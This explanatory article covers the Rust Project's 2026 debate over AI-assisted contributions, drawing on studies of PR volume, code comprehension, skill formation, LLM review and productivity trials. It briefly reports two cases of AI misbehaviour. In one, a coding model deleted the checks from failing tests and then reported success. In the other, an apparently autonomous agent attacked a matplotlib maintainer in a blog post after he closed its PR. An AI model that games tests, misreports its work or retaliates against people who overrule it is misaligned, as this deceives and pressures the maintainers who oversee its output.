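Evidence from other projects supports much of this, but the effect is smaller than the complaints suggest. Afroz and colleagues examined 294 popular repositories with about 1.2 million PRs. In 2025, these repositories received 6.8% more PRs than the trends of 2023 and 2024 predicted. That increase was about 520 PRs a week in total, or fewer than two per repository. The share that maintainers merged fell by only about 1%.

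The change was much larger for people who submitted exactly one PR to a repository. Their merge rate was 18% below the prediction, a fall from about half to about two in five. But they sent only about 25 of the 520 extra PRs a week. Nearly all the rest came from contributors who submitted more than once, a group that includes anyone who sent two bad PRs and left. The results fit the complaint that newcomers' PRs had become less useful, but one-time contributors were not flooding these projects in 2025. The method also can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed that year, and the data end before the surge that Rust's moderators described.

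*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) covers that later period. A search of 10,000 repositories found 1,786 PRs that maintainers had explicitly marked as slop. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed near that level through July. The timing matches the moderators' account, although some of the rise may be due to more maintainers using the word "slop". Only 76 repositories had any marked PRs, and two of those had 42% of the total. The count is a minimum, because most projects have no such label.

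Maintainers merged fewer than 1% of the marked PRs, which is unsurprising given the label. Half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours, and the typical PR had a single comment, so obvious slop is evidently quick to reject. But Rust reviewers found plausible PRs the most draining, and those take a long time to recognise and may never get a label. Only 14% of PR authors disclosed their AI use at the start, which supports Zalathar's complaint about concealment. Just 4% protested when maintainers flagged or closed their PR, so the kind of open hostility Young described seems rare, at least for PRs.

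The maintainers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, saw a pattern closer to Rust's. PyTorch's *PR Count increase as of May 2026* (2026) reports many more PRs from both regular and new contributors, but merges did not keep pace. The post suggests two reasons: many of the PRs were poor, and the project was already short of reviewers. With too few reviewers, even good PRs would mostly lengthen the queue.

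Studies of PRs written by coding agents give the complaints mixed support. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 PRs made with Claude Code, more than half of them without changes. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), acceptance ranged from 83% for OpenAI's Codex to 45% for GitHub's Copilot. But according to the overview in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), projects accept agents' PRs less often than people's, even when the same authors submit both to the same projects.

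A high acceptance rate also means little if nobody reviews the code closely. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written PRs in popular repositories. Fewer than two in five had any recorded review, and in most of those the only reviewers were other agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. Still, rust-lang/rust requires a person's approval for nearly every change, so these rates are weak evidence of how such PRs would do there.

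Skilled use probably also explains part of the difference. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that agents' PRs contained suspicious security patterns no more often than human PRs, possibly because people gave the agents small, well-defined tasks. Rust's reviewers were complaining about people who gave their agents much less guidance. *Not All Agents Are Equal* also identifies human attention as the scarce resource as the number of agents grows. By June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million PRs a month on GitHub, according to company figures in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

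That paper also cites the largest estimate of review delays. Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work, compared periods of low and high AI use among 22,000 developers. The median PR spent more than five times as long in review when AI use was highest. These developers belonged to organisations that track their work, so the figure doesn't apply directly to volunteers.

### Common ground and remedies short of a ban

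Matsakis ended his February summary with six points on which he found agreement across the whole range of opinion:

- maintainers have too much work, and the project has to address this;
- careless use of AI produces bad code;
- contributors must understand their contributions and stand behind them;
- reviewers should be able to reject poor work without a long justification;
- AI-written text in issues and PR descriptions is especially harmful;
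- effort used to signal commitment, and AI has broken that signal.

The fourth point was already the compiler team's rule on burdensome PRs, and the August policy turned the third and fifth into requirements. But the two sides disagreed about whether a careful person may submit AI-written code, and none of the six points settles that.

Several people proposed replacing the lost signal with reputation. David Wood, co-lead of the compiler team, expected projects to need something like email spam filters, or a web of trust in which established members vouch for newcomers. Ghostty, a terminal program, already closes PRs automatically if no maintainer has vouched for the author. Oli Scherer suggested trusting team members to use AI while expecting newcomers' work to be "obviously free of AI". This double standard would make moderation easier but widen the gap between insiders and everyone else.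 The August policy includes a limited version of it, an exception that lets organisation members submit LLM-written changes to critical code.

Marco Ieni, of the infrastructure team, wanted reviewers to be able to filter PRs by whether the author was a member or had contributed a certain number of times before. Each reviewer could then decide how much risk to accept, and nobody would be banned. But a contribution count is easy to inflate, especially when small PRs take little effort to produce. One Reddit user quoted by Afroz and colleagues warned that people were already building realistic GitHub profiles to prepare attacks on software. Raskin and colleagues describe a different kind of filter, a bot that flags new accounts and people who copy unusually many repositories in a day.

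In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 73% said they were likely to adopt stricter automated checks and 71% favoured closing PRs with obvious red flags without reading them. Only 39% were likely to require verified identity or an endorsement. Projects seem to prefer judging the submission to judging the person, even though AI has made submissions harder to judge. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether blocking users or restricting newcomers is sustainable in the long run.

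Ieni also suggested having an AI do a first review. However, *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers handled about 10% more PRs, and 14% more comments on each, after their projects adopted an AI reviewer.

TC and Jung favoured an easier step, asking authors to confirm in the PR that they had checked the whole change. Jung accepted that some people would lie, but thought most wanted to help and would benefit from a clear rule.

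Paying maintainers would give existing reviewers more hours, though it can't quickly produce experienced compiler reviewers. Wood wanted Rust to accept money from AI companies to support its maintainers, despite his colleagues' objections to those companies. Matsakis thought it unsustainable for highly valued companies to create work for volunteers, and quoted a developer paid to maintain Python who said that chores feel different when they are a job. TC also wanted the companies to give project members generous access to their best models. Jieyou Xu declined that offer in advance, saying they needed "less noise" in the contributions they reviewed.

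## Why did some maintainers want AI-written code kept out?

Some Rust maintainers would have objected to AI-written code even if it had added no work for reviewers and raised no ethical or legal questions. They worried about what happens to a project when its members stop writing the code themselves, and about mistakes that nobody would notice. Nicholas Nethercote of the compiler team made the broadest case in the Rust Project's February 2026 document. He and his colleagues were judging the models of that time, but much of their argument does not depend on how good those models were.

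### Programming as theory building

Nethercote drew on *Programming as Theory Building*, an essay in which the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that programmers' main product is their own understanding of a program, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a "theory", a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to its task, justify the way it works, and see how a new feature should fit in. Naur thought nobody could write this last ability down as rules, because it depends on noticing similarities, much as people recognise a face or a tune.

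His main example was a compiler that group A had written and group B wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, full documentation, written design discussions and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed patches that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. Members of group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested simpler solutions that used the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that later additions had made it useless.

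Naur concluded that a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if people still run it. Newcomers can learn the theory only by working closely with people who already have it.

Nethercote applied this to LLMs. If programmers' mental models matter at least as much as the source code, and programmers build those models by doing the work, then handing the work to LLMs may leave a project with code that its programmers no longer understand. Jieyou Xu reported difficulty forming a mental model of code that someone or something else had written.

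Naur's evidence was thin, consisting of the compiler and a 200,000-line industrial monitoring system, whose most experienced programmers diagnosed faults almost entirely from their own knowledge and the annotated code. His argument is also about who understands a program, and that is not always the person who typed it. The contributor rami3l described using an LLM to help move the tests of rustup, Rust's installer, to a new design. rami3l designed the new test interfaces and converted some tests by hand as examples for the LLM to follow. The LLM then did over 80% of one large batch, which rami3l reviewed. This probably led to little loss of understanding, because rami3l directed the work and already had the theory.

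It is less clear whether an LLM could hold the theory itself. Naur thought only people could, but a capable enough model might be able to do everything he listed, which was to explain, justify and adapt a program. Nadrieril, another compiler team member, objected that LLMs have no staying power and that "anything they learn dies with them". TC's answer to this kind of problem was to write more down, since models need the same documentation that newcomers have always needed. That would help, but group B had excellent documentation and still failed to understand the design.

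*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how much understanding people lose when an LLM helps write their code. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with an LLM chat, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them.

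| Code | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with an LLM | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Participants understood their LLM-assisted code a little less well than code they had written alone, but far better than unfamiliar code. This supports Nethercote's premise but suggests that the loss of understanding is fairly small, at least for single methods people had worked on in the same session. People who relied heavily on the LLM and engaged little with the task did significantly worse. The LLM was a small model running on the researchers' own hardware, and it often needed help. Five participants said that making errors while programming had taught them where to look later, and a stronger model would have left them fewer errors to learn from.

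The loss was larger when an agent edited the code directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users met more of the game's requirements but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

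Nethercote's concern became one of the policy's stated aims. Nelson wrote that the rules should help ensure "we have a mental model of our code" and named Isaac Asimov's story "Profession" as an influence. In the story, most people learn their trades almost instantly from tapes, and society depends on the few who can think without them.

### "Judge the code, not the coder"

Nethercote later added an update about a "bizarre event", probably one that the programmer Simon Willison described on his blog. According to Willison (2026), an account that appeared to be an autonomous agent opened a PR for matplotlib, a Python charting library, to address a minor performance issue labeled "Good first issue". The maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the PR, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him for prejudice.

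Nethercote argued that a project needs more than code: it also needs committed people who share an understanding of what the program does and why. He was answering the slogan "Judge the code, not the coder", which he expected people to raise in such cases. The slogan appeals to fairness, since identical patches seem to deserve identical treatment, but a patch from an unattended agent doesn't add to that group of people, as the same patch from someone who understands it can. Nadrieril made a similar point in a comment that Matsakis quoted, saying that merging an LLM-generated PR does nothing for the group of people who come back, learn and share what they know.

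Nethercote's argument is weaker against one-off contributions in general. Many people fix one bug and never return, and Rust's maintainers are usually glad to have the fix. Nethercote could reply that someone who fixed a bug by hand has learned something and might come back. His argument also gives little reason to object when an established maintainer uses an LLM, because that person already belongs to the community.

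### Who learns from an easy bug?

The matplotlib issue was the kind that many projects set aside for beginners. Rust labels such issues `E-easy`, and Nethercote wrote that an LLM that fixes one "steals a human's learning opportunity". Even a perfect fix by an LLM would be a loss, because newcomers could no longer practise on that bug.

Other contributors worried about newcomers who use LLMs themselves. Ralf Jung thought the tools could be excellent for experts, but that using them "too much too early" could stop a person from becoming one. The contributor fee1-dead was concerned that if the project made AI easy to use, people would tend to choose the easiest option, and that those new to Rust would be the least able to judge what they lose by it. For that reason, fee1-dead wanted the project to discourage AI use, and argued that experienced users would lose little if it did.

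Several experiments support at least part of this. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI assistance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) describes the participants as 52 junior engineers. According to Anthropic, the AI company behind the trial, those with AI averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to check an LLM's work. The AI group was not significantly faster. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so the result went against its commercial interest.

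Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. InfoQ reported that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked conceptual questions may already have been better learners.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment in which 29 students completed a programming task with AI and 26 without it. The AI users averaged 89% on the task and the others 69%. But on a quiz about the material 48 hours later, the AI users scored 39% and the others 52%. Twelve AI users could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one student in the other group.

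The wider evidence is more mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews learning experiments whose results ranged from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. In a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, an ordinary chatbot lowered later exam scores by 17%, but a version that gave hints instead of solutions did no detectable harm. In another trial with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who gained most had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains when they had to work without it.

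*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) found similar evidence outside the laboratory. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025, and concluded that skills suffer when AI replaces practice, while AI that complements practice may speed up learning. Few of these studies followed people for long after they used AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the results of Shen and Tamkin and similar trials don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

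This fits Jung's phrase "too much too early" better than a claim that any use of AI harms learning. It also partly supports the policy's distinction between asking an LLM questions and having it create code, and the Rust Project's request that people fix `E-easy` issues themselves.

Matsakis, by contrast, thought AI could bring in newcomers who had stayed away because of a language barrier or the difficulty of getting into Rust's "baroque codebase". Even lcnr, who opposed LLM-generated code, thought LLMs were fine for getting to know a new part of the compiler. The experiments can't show whether AI would bring in more newcomers, because they measure how much participants learned, not how many people would otherwise have given up before they began.

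### Mistakes that the compiler cannot catch

Coding agents work well in Rust partly because, when the compiler rejects their code, they can use its error messages to try again. scottmcm warned that this feedback is much less useful when the agent is changing the compiler itself, because type checks don't catch miscompilations.

For example, suppose a program hands out numbered tickets:

```text
ticket = next
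next = next + 1
return ticket
```

If `next` starts at 5, the program returns 5 and saves 6 for the next customer. Now suppose someone adds an optimisation to the compiler that removes unnecessary copies. It sees that `ticket` is a copy of `next`, deletes the copy, and uses `next` instead:

```text
next = next + 1
return next
```

The program now returns 6. The optimisation is safe only if `next` doesn't change between the copy and its use, and the optimisation's author forgot to check for that. The program still passes type checking because both variables hold whole numbers. Rust can't catch the mistake in the optimisation's own code either, because the compiler represents both variables with the same internal type. The optimisation will pass any test in which the original variable stays the same. A programmer who investigates why the ticket number is wrong will find no mistake in their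 own source code.

People also make mistakes like this, which scottmcm called "incredibly easy" to write. The argument is that LLMs lose one of their main advantages in this code, while their mistakes remain just as hard to see. scottmcm added that if AI companies trusted AI with subtle safety rules, they would keep writing C++ and have an AI check it instead of using Rust.

That jibe proves little, since a company might sensibly want both an AI and a strict compiler. But scottmcm was also willing to trust AI more given a tool like Alive2, which checks whether optimisations in LLVM preserve the meaning of a program. TC, one of the strongest supporters of AI, likewise thought models were most impressive when they could check their own answers. TC wrote that they were already good at writing proofs for software such as Lean to verify, provided that someone made sure they were proving the right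 statement. A tool like Alive2 for Rust's own optimisations would considerably weaken scottmcm's objection, whoever wrote the code.

The policy restricts LLM-written code that could affect soundness. That doesn't quite cover the ticket program, because returning 6 instead of 5 is wrong but isn't undefined behaviour. The Rust Project's guide for reviewers includes a looser test, whether wrong code looks wrong, which fits the danger better.

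### Can careful review make up for it?

Supporters of AI could reply that a person should read all LLM-written code closely before anyone merges it. Turbo87, who is on the team that runs Rust's package registry, reported always reviewing and polishing an agent's output. Marco Ieni never merged code without reviewing it personally.

Nadrieril called the idea that people will thoroughly review an LLM's code "a sweet lie". In Nadrieril's experience, thorough review is more tiring and less enjoyable than writing code, except when the code is repetitive, and an LLM makes this far worse because the reviewer can't trust anything. Nadrieril thought some people might manage a thorough review once, but doubted that anyone would do it every time. Nethercote agreed that close supervision could work for a senior developer with "iron discipline", but thought most people would become less vigilant over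 time.

lcnr had a concrete example. While working on the search graph, part of the machinery behind Rust's type checking, lcnr tried an editor feature that suggested text. Some of its suggested comments were wrong but looked reasonable, and lcnr used several without noticing. This is one anecdote, and it concerns comments instead of running code. Still, lcnr belongs to both the types and compiler teams, so a newcomer would probably have done no better.

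Reviews may also be poorly suited to catching mistakes in LLM-written code. The contributor epage, whom Matsakis quoted, argued that reviews mainly keep other people informed, spread good practice and prevent the project from depending on one person's knowledge. They aren't good at catching small errors, because reviewers normally rely on the author to have thought about the details. When an LLM writes the code, its user becomes the first reviewer, and nobody has thought through the details as an author would. epage expected people who had to check every line to burn out or start approving changes without reading them properly.

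Participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues behaved somewhat as these critics feared. Using the LLM cut their average programming time from about 25 minutes to under 15, but they didn't spend the time they saved on extra checks. Ten said they had examined the generated code only superficially. Balepur and colleagues also found that students who automatically accepted an agent's edits had lower comprehension. Linebender, a group of open-source Rust graphics projects, warns in its LLM policy that people overestimate how well they understand code when an agent took most of the initiative.

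Review is still useful. The students who accepted edits automatically were hardly reviewing at all, and participants in the Java experiment found 80% of the errors planted in their LLM-assisted code. But reviewers can still miss mistakes, which is a good reason not to depend on review alone where a missed mistake could do serious harm. Jung wanted to explore using LLMs as additional reviewers, after hearing that Linux kernel developers had some success with carefully written, project-specific prompts. The Rust Project now advises against relying on the model that wrote a change as its only reviewer, because LLMs sometimes rate their own output more favorably.

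### Has the code improved since February?

Nethercote had spent part of February reviewing Rust code and documentation from the latest models. He found the documentation very good sentence by sentence, but repetitive and badly organised as a whole. The code seemed reasonable up close, but its style was inconsistent and its order strange, and he wouldn't have approved it. However, he had reviewed just one codebase, briefly, and didn't know it well. At the same time, TC and Ieni were finding that the newest models had become much more useful.

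Models have improved since then, so Nethercote's complaints about structure may no longer apply to the best ones. The later evidence from Rust is mostly about people's experience of the code. In August, the Rust Project's policy listed as an agreed fact that many people find LLM-written code "deeply unpleasant to read or review", but it included no error rate.

Research on other codebases is only partly relevant. High merge rates for agents' PRs don't rule out subtle mistakes in the merged code. In the web-game experiment, the agent's code gave students a better starting point when they later had to extend the game without the agent, but their weaker understanding cancelled out much of the benefit. That agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and a browser game is very different from a compiler. These results are little help in estimating how often a current model, working with an experienced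 compiler developer, would introduce a miscompilation.

### Can a project stay in the middle?

Nethercote predicted that codebases would end up more than 90% human-written or more than 90% LLM-written, with "very little in between". He thought a project that accepted a significant amount of LLM output would have incentives to accept more, and he didn't expect the LLM-heavy codebases to be good. scottmcm similarly feared a "slop tipping point", after which companies would find that they no longer knew how their own software worked.

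Oli Scherer described how LLMs could make a codebase more repetitive. A programmer who keeps writing the same tedious code may eventually get annoyed enough to create a shortcut that makes it unnecessary. With an LLM, the programmer never feels that annoyance, so the repetitive code multiplies. The codebase then becomes more tedious to work on by hand, which gives the next person another reason to use an LLM.

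This is plausible, but Nethercote offered no data, and a project can resist the incentives by setting limits, such as Rust's circuit breaker. If LLM-written PRs became common enough to trigger it repeatedly, Rust would stay in the middle range that Nethercote expected to be almost empty. But the circuit breaker counts PRs, not lines of code or how many people understand them, so a few very large LLM-written changes could alter the codebase a great deal without triggering it.

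Several of Nethercote's colleagues thought resisting LLMs was pointless. Kobzol expected almost everyone to use agents eventually, and Benno Lossin, who had mostly found them disappointing, wrote that "the cat is out of the bag". Nethercote conceded that LLMs might be here to stay elsewhere, but he argued that Rust's contributors are the Rust project and can decide how it works and what they will accept.

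He was right that a prediction about the software industry doesn't determine what one project should merge. A project can keep a rule that most of the industry rejects, as long as enough of its members want it. Turbo87 made the more practical objection that if Rust banned AI contributions, people would keep making them but stop disclosing that they had used AI.

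## Why did other maintainers want to keep using AI?

The contributors who used AI most argued that the tools behind careless pull requests also produced useful work for Rust when people checked the output, including some work that nobody would otherwise have done. Most of their examples in the Rust Project's February 2026 document come from the work around the compiler, such as specifications, tests, servers and scripts.

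### What they used it for

Niko Matsakis wrote that he felt "empowered" by AI. He said he could take on almost any problem because it helped him work through the difficulties and took over some of the drudgery. Web page layout and GitHub's automation system, which used to stop him, no longer did. He sometimes threw away the AI's code and started again, but he often couldn't have written the replacement without the AI's draft.

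Pete LeVasseur, who works on the FLS, a specification of the Rust language, had been sceptical of AI. In 2024 LeVasseur saw an acquaintance get mocked for filling a codebase at work with unchecked suggestions from Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. Newer models changed LeVasseur's mind, and the best example was the specification's glossary.

The FLS defined its terms in both the glossary and the chapters. People maintained the two separately, and the definitions drifted apart, which is a bug in a document meant to settle what words mean. Once the chapters had a format for marking definitions, an agent gradually moved the glossary into them so that a program could generate the whole glossary from a single source. LeVasseur thought people would probably never have got around to doing this by hand. But in February the change, one of the supporters' best examples, had still not been merged because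 it needed to be split into phases that were easier to review.

LeVasseur also had an LLM build tools for a group that writes coding guidelines for safety-critical Rust. A few members were doing most of the group's reviews, so one tool looks up the other members on a list and sends them requests for help. A second tool converts contributors' text into the less familiar format that the guidelines use. This is a promising way to use AI to ease the review shortage, because the LLM writes a small program once and reviewers don't have to deal with LLM output every day.

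The contributor rami3l used an LLM to do most of a large batch of test conversions for rustup, and noted that before LLMs, Cargo had to ask a crowd of volunteers to do a similar job. rami3l was still sceptical of LLMs in general, but said that the rustup work dated from mid-2025 and that newer models must be better at it.

Marco Ieni used AI to set up the project's infrastructure. Ieni described the desired result in ordinary language, and the AI wrote the code in Terraform, a language for configuring servers and cloud services. Ieni then checked that the code was correct and secure. A mistake in this code could be serious, but it would affect the project's own servers, while a mistake in the compiler affects everyone who compiles a program with it.

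In most of these cases, the person knew what a correct result looked like before the AI started. Few of the examples involved the compiler itself. Oli Scherer asked to hear about more successes with the compiler, and said the ones people had reported so far were the kind of small tasks he already considered suitable.

### Why experiences differed so much

TC agreed that AI had until recently been counterproductive for serious work, because finding and fixing its errors took longer than doing the task without it. But TC thought the best models had moved from "anything in, garbage out" to "garbage in, garbage out". Good results still took "careful engineering". The user had to break the problem down, supply the right background and tools, and keep track of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

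TC thought most colleagues were judging AI on outdated information, because the best models were expensive and few people had spent the previous two or three months learning to use them. Others also noticed that the models had recently improved. Ieni dated the improvement to the releases of Codex 5.2 and Opus 4.5, and Willison (2026), in *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail*, described a genre of posts saying that coding agents "got good in November".

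This argument is hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any bad result on an old model or poor technique. But it fits poorly with the experience of Ben Kimock, of the compiler team, who had tried "very hard" to make the tools work, with help from serious AI enthusiasts, and still found them slower than working alone.

Two attempts to translate code into Rust show how much the method can matter. Around mid-2025, the contributor yaahc tested an AI tool for translating C into Rust. The tool's author claimed that fuzz testing made it extremely effective, but the tool generated fuzz tests without ever running them. When yaahc ran them, they immediately found an input for which the C and Rust versions gave different results. After several fixes failed, the model deleted the checks from the tests and reported success.

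The second attempt was part of Ladybird, a web browser whose developers were adopting Rust. Willison (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, quotes the developer Andreas Kling, who used two coding agents to translate parts of the browser's JavaScript engine. Kling decided what to translate, and began with fairly self-contained parts that already had extensive tests. He also had newer models, so the better result can't be credited entirely to his method. But his project did have the independent tests and the person in charge that yaahc found missing from the C translator.

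Turbo87 called AI a multiplier that let people who did good work do even better work in the same time, but also let people who produced garbage produce "garbage at scale". Turbo87 didn't know how to deal with the garbage, but thought the project should still be able to benefit from the good work. Kimock made a similar but gloomier point, calling AI a "bad idea amplifier" that makes a poorly understood program look much better than it is.

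AI can multiply a contributor's output, but whether that helps Rust depends on who is using it. If one careful contributor and nine careless ones each submit two PRs instead of one, reviewers get two good PRs and eighteen bad ones. The proportion of good PRs is unchanged, but reviewers have twice as much to read.

Turbo87 proposed that authors disclose whether AI had given no, minimal or substantive assistance, so that reviewers could look harder at a PR or ignore it. Turbo87 also suggested different rules for different teams, since some have far more to review than others. Rust's teams do have different rules. The *AI POLICY* of rust-analyzer, which provides Rust support for code editors, lets contributors use AI as long as they take responsibility for the code and explain it in their own words.

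Better models may also help less than TC hoped. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), whose title states its main finding, criticises earlier comparisons of coding agents for not separating the effects of the model, the tool and the user.

### What Matsakis wanted from the project

Matsakis wanted Rust to "enthusiastically embrace AI as a first-class way of using Rust", though not the only way. He said he wasn't proposing this, because he knew others had concerns. According to his summary of the debate, it would mean making Rust's tools work well with agents, designing workflows around AI, and working on problems such as power use and unequal access. Whether the compiler should contain AI-written code is a separate question, since a project could help its users program with AI and still write its own compiler by hand.

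David Wood was persuaded that Rust should help users who program with AI, since they were already doing so. But he thought the project should deal with the burden on its maintainers before discussing AI's opportunities. Scherer didn't want AI tools or documentation to take up any of the project's resources, even space in discussions. Matsakis replied that the project could write documentation for people and add signposts to direct AI tools to the right place.

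Matsakis is a senior engineer at Amazon, which sells AI services and so stands to gain from wider use of AI. His own work on agents, however, aims to give users more control over them. In a description of his 2026 talk *RIIIR*, he compared this goal to code editors that anyone can extend, and objected that many extensions for coding agents work with only one company's agent.

### Uses that the critics accepted

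Many of the strongest critics of LLMs had found some use for them, most often search. The contributor scottmcm, who wrote that AI generation made him think "99.99% of everything is slop", had great success asking where in the compiler to get a `Span`, the object that records a location in source code. Wood didn't generate code with AI, but valued an internal tool at his employer, the chip designer Arm, for searching more than 10,000 pages of documentation. Jieyou Xu used AI only to find links, then read the linked pages rather than rely on the AI's account of them.

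LLMs also helped people check their own work. Benno Lossin had one ask questions about a finished piece of work, and its "dumb" questions led Lossin to the right idea. The program manager Tomas Sedovic thought AI's emissions outweighed all its benefits, but had used an LLM to compare his own blog drafts with the project's usual style. It caught the kinds of problems TC had been correcting by hand, which saved TC time.

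In each case, the user could check the answer quickly, and nobody else had to read the LLM's text. Opening a link shows whether it leads to the right page, and a silly question wastes only a moment. Omissions are harder to notice. When lcnr asked an LLM to turn the results of a crater run on published packages into a table, it left out some of the packages, and a reader couldn't have known that from the table alone.

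Some critics also accepted AI for tedious code. scottmcm did not object to using it for repetitive edits, which he compared to a much smarter search-and-replace. Nadrieril enjoyed using LLMs to write procedural macros, programs that generate other Rust code, because writing them was "no fun" and mistakes mattered less. Nadrieril was speaking as someone who writes code, however, and as a compiler maintainer objected to LLMs.

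The August policy follows this division fairly closely. In the announcement, Nelson gave examples of LLM use that had respected the community. People had used LLMs to find confusing compiler messages that newcomers might encounter, and to look for overlooked effects of a proposed language change on other parts of Rust. In both cases, an LLM finds a possible problem and people decide what to do about it.

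### Should AI review pull requests?

Several contributors wanted to use AI to manage the flood of AI-written work. They wanted an LLM to review each PR first, so that the author could fix obvious problems before a person spent time on it. Ieni also wanted AI to do the initial sorting of bug reports, with a person confirming its decisions.

gmarcosb, the Google engineer, had seen LLM summaries and reviews work well in the repository for Matter, a standard for smart-home devices. gmarcosb offered to set up the same system for Rust, at first only for people who requested it by typing `/gemini review`. Gemini is Google's own model, but gmarcosb was also willing to set up a competitor's. TC, who had found well-prepared models to be "surprisingly strong and careful reviewers", suggested starting with the repository for the Rust Reference, the language's manual. People could learn there how far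 to trust the reviews before trying them on the compiler.

Ralf Jung, who also wanted to try LLM reviews, insisted that they could not replace a person's review or approval.

Others doubted that the reviews would be any good. Xu had tried Copilot's reviews several times and got nothing but typo corrections, which the project's automatic checks already provide. blyxyas, who works on the linter Clippy, had used many models extensively and thought nobody should trust their reviews. scottmcm argued that an LLM able to detect the real problems in a change would have avoided them when writing it.

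scottmcm's argument is neat but too strong. People miss mistakes in their own writing that they would catch in someone else's, and a model may likewise find a flaw when told to look for one. The author of a bad PR may also have used a weaker model, or lacked prompts like those the Linux developers had written for their reviews.

The objection about dependence would apply even if the reviews were excellent. If Rust came to need an LLM to keep up with its PRs, a company could raise the price, change the model or withdraw it, and leave the project with more work than its people could handle. The moderator apiraino pointed to a recent outage of Anthropic's Claude and argued that an open-source project shouldn't endorse a proprietary service that charges for each request. Jung warned of an "unhealthy dependency" and suggested that Rust could run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download,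 on its own machines. He had heard that some were getting close to the best proprietary models, but apiraino thought they were worse and would fall further behind.

Running its own model would protect Rust from a supplier's decisions, but the project would still have to pay for computers to run it and people to maintain it. Reviewers could also still gradually lose the habit of looking for problems themselves.

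Under the adopted policy, review bots can only give advice, so Rust could switch them off without changing how it approves code. One stated aim of the Rust Project's rules is to avoid making Rust "pay-to-play", so that people who can't afford a model, or don't want one, can still contribute.

### Does AI make developers faster?

Kimock and Xu both reported that AI slowed them down. Kimock compared it with the alternatives for each kind of task:

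- for a demo, it was slower than drawing a mock-up in a design program;
- for reorganising code, it was much worse than the standard features of a code editor;
- for a new feature, it took longer than writing the feature by hand;
- for debugging, it was rarely better than explaining the problem to a rubber duck, and Claude tended to blame conflicts between threads in programs that had only one thread.

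Xu lost time getting the tools to produce the right code, then reviewing and fixing it.

Personal reports like these, and Ieni's report of higher productivity, can easily be wrong, so trials that assign AI at random are more informative. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) summarises three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, in which access to a coding assistant increased the number of completed tasks by about 26%. But according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers accounted for most of the gain, and senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes a trial with 96 Google engineers in which those with AI were about 21% faster, though the result became less statistically significant after the researchers controlled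 for other factors.

METR, an organisation that studies the abilities of AI systems, ran the trials closest to Rust's situation (METR, 2026). Experienced open-source developers working on their existing projects listed their tasks in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The first trial ran from February to June 2025, and METR began a second that August with newer tools.

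| Developers | Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 from the original group | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The first result supports Kimock and Xu. The developers had believed AI was making them faster, which is a good reason to be cautious about the supporters' accounts. In the second trial, both groups were faster with AI on average, but both intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

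METR thought the second trial probably underestimated the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part, especially since METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. So the trial lost some of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

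The first trial had a similar weakness. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* about keeping important or daunting tasks out of the trial. The participant thought anyone still citing its result three months later would be making a mistake.

METR also had trouble measuring time when developers ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked. Kimock could imagine being productive with AI only by running many sessions and constantly switching between them. If most of the gain comes from working this way, METR's trial was poorly suited to detecting it.

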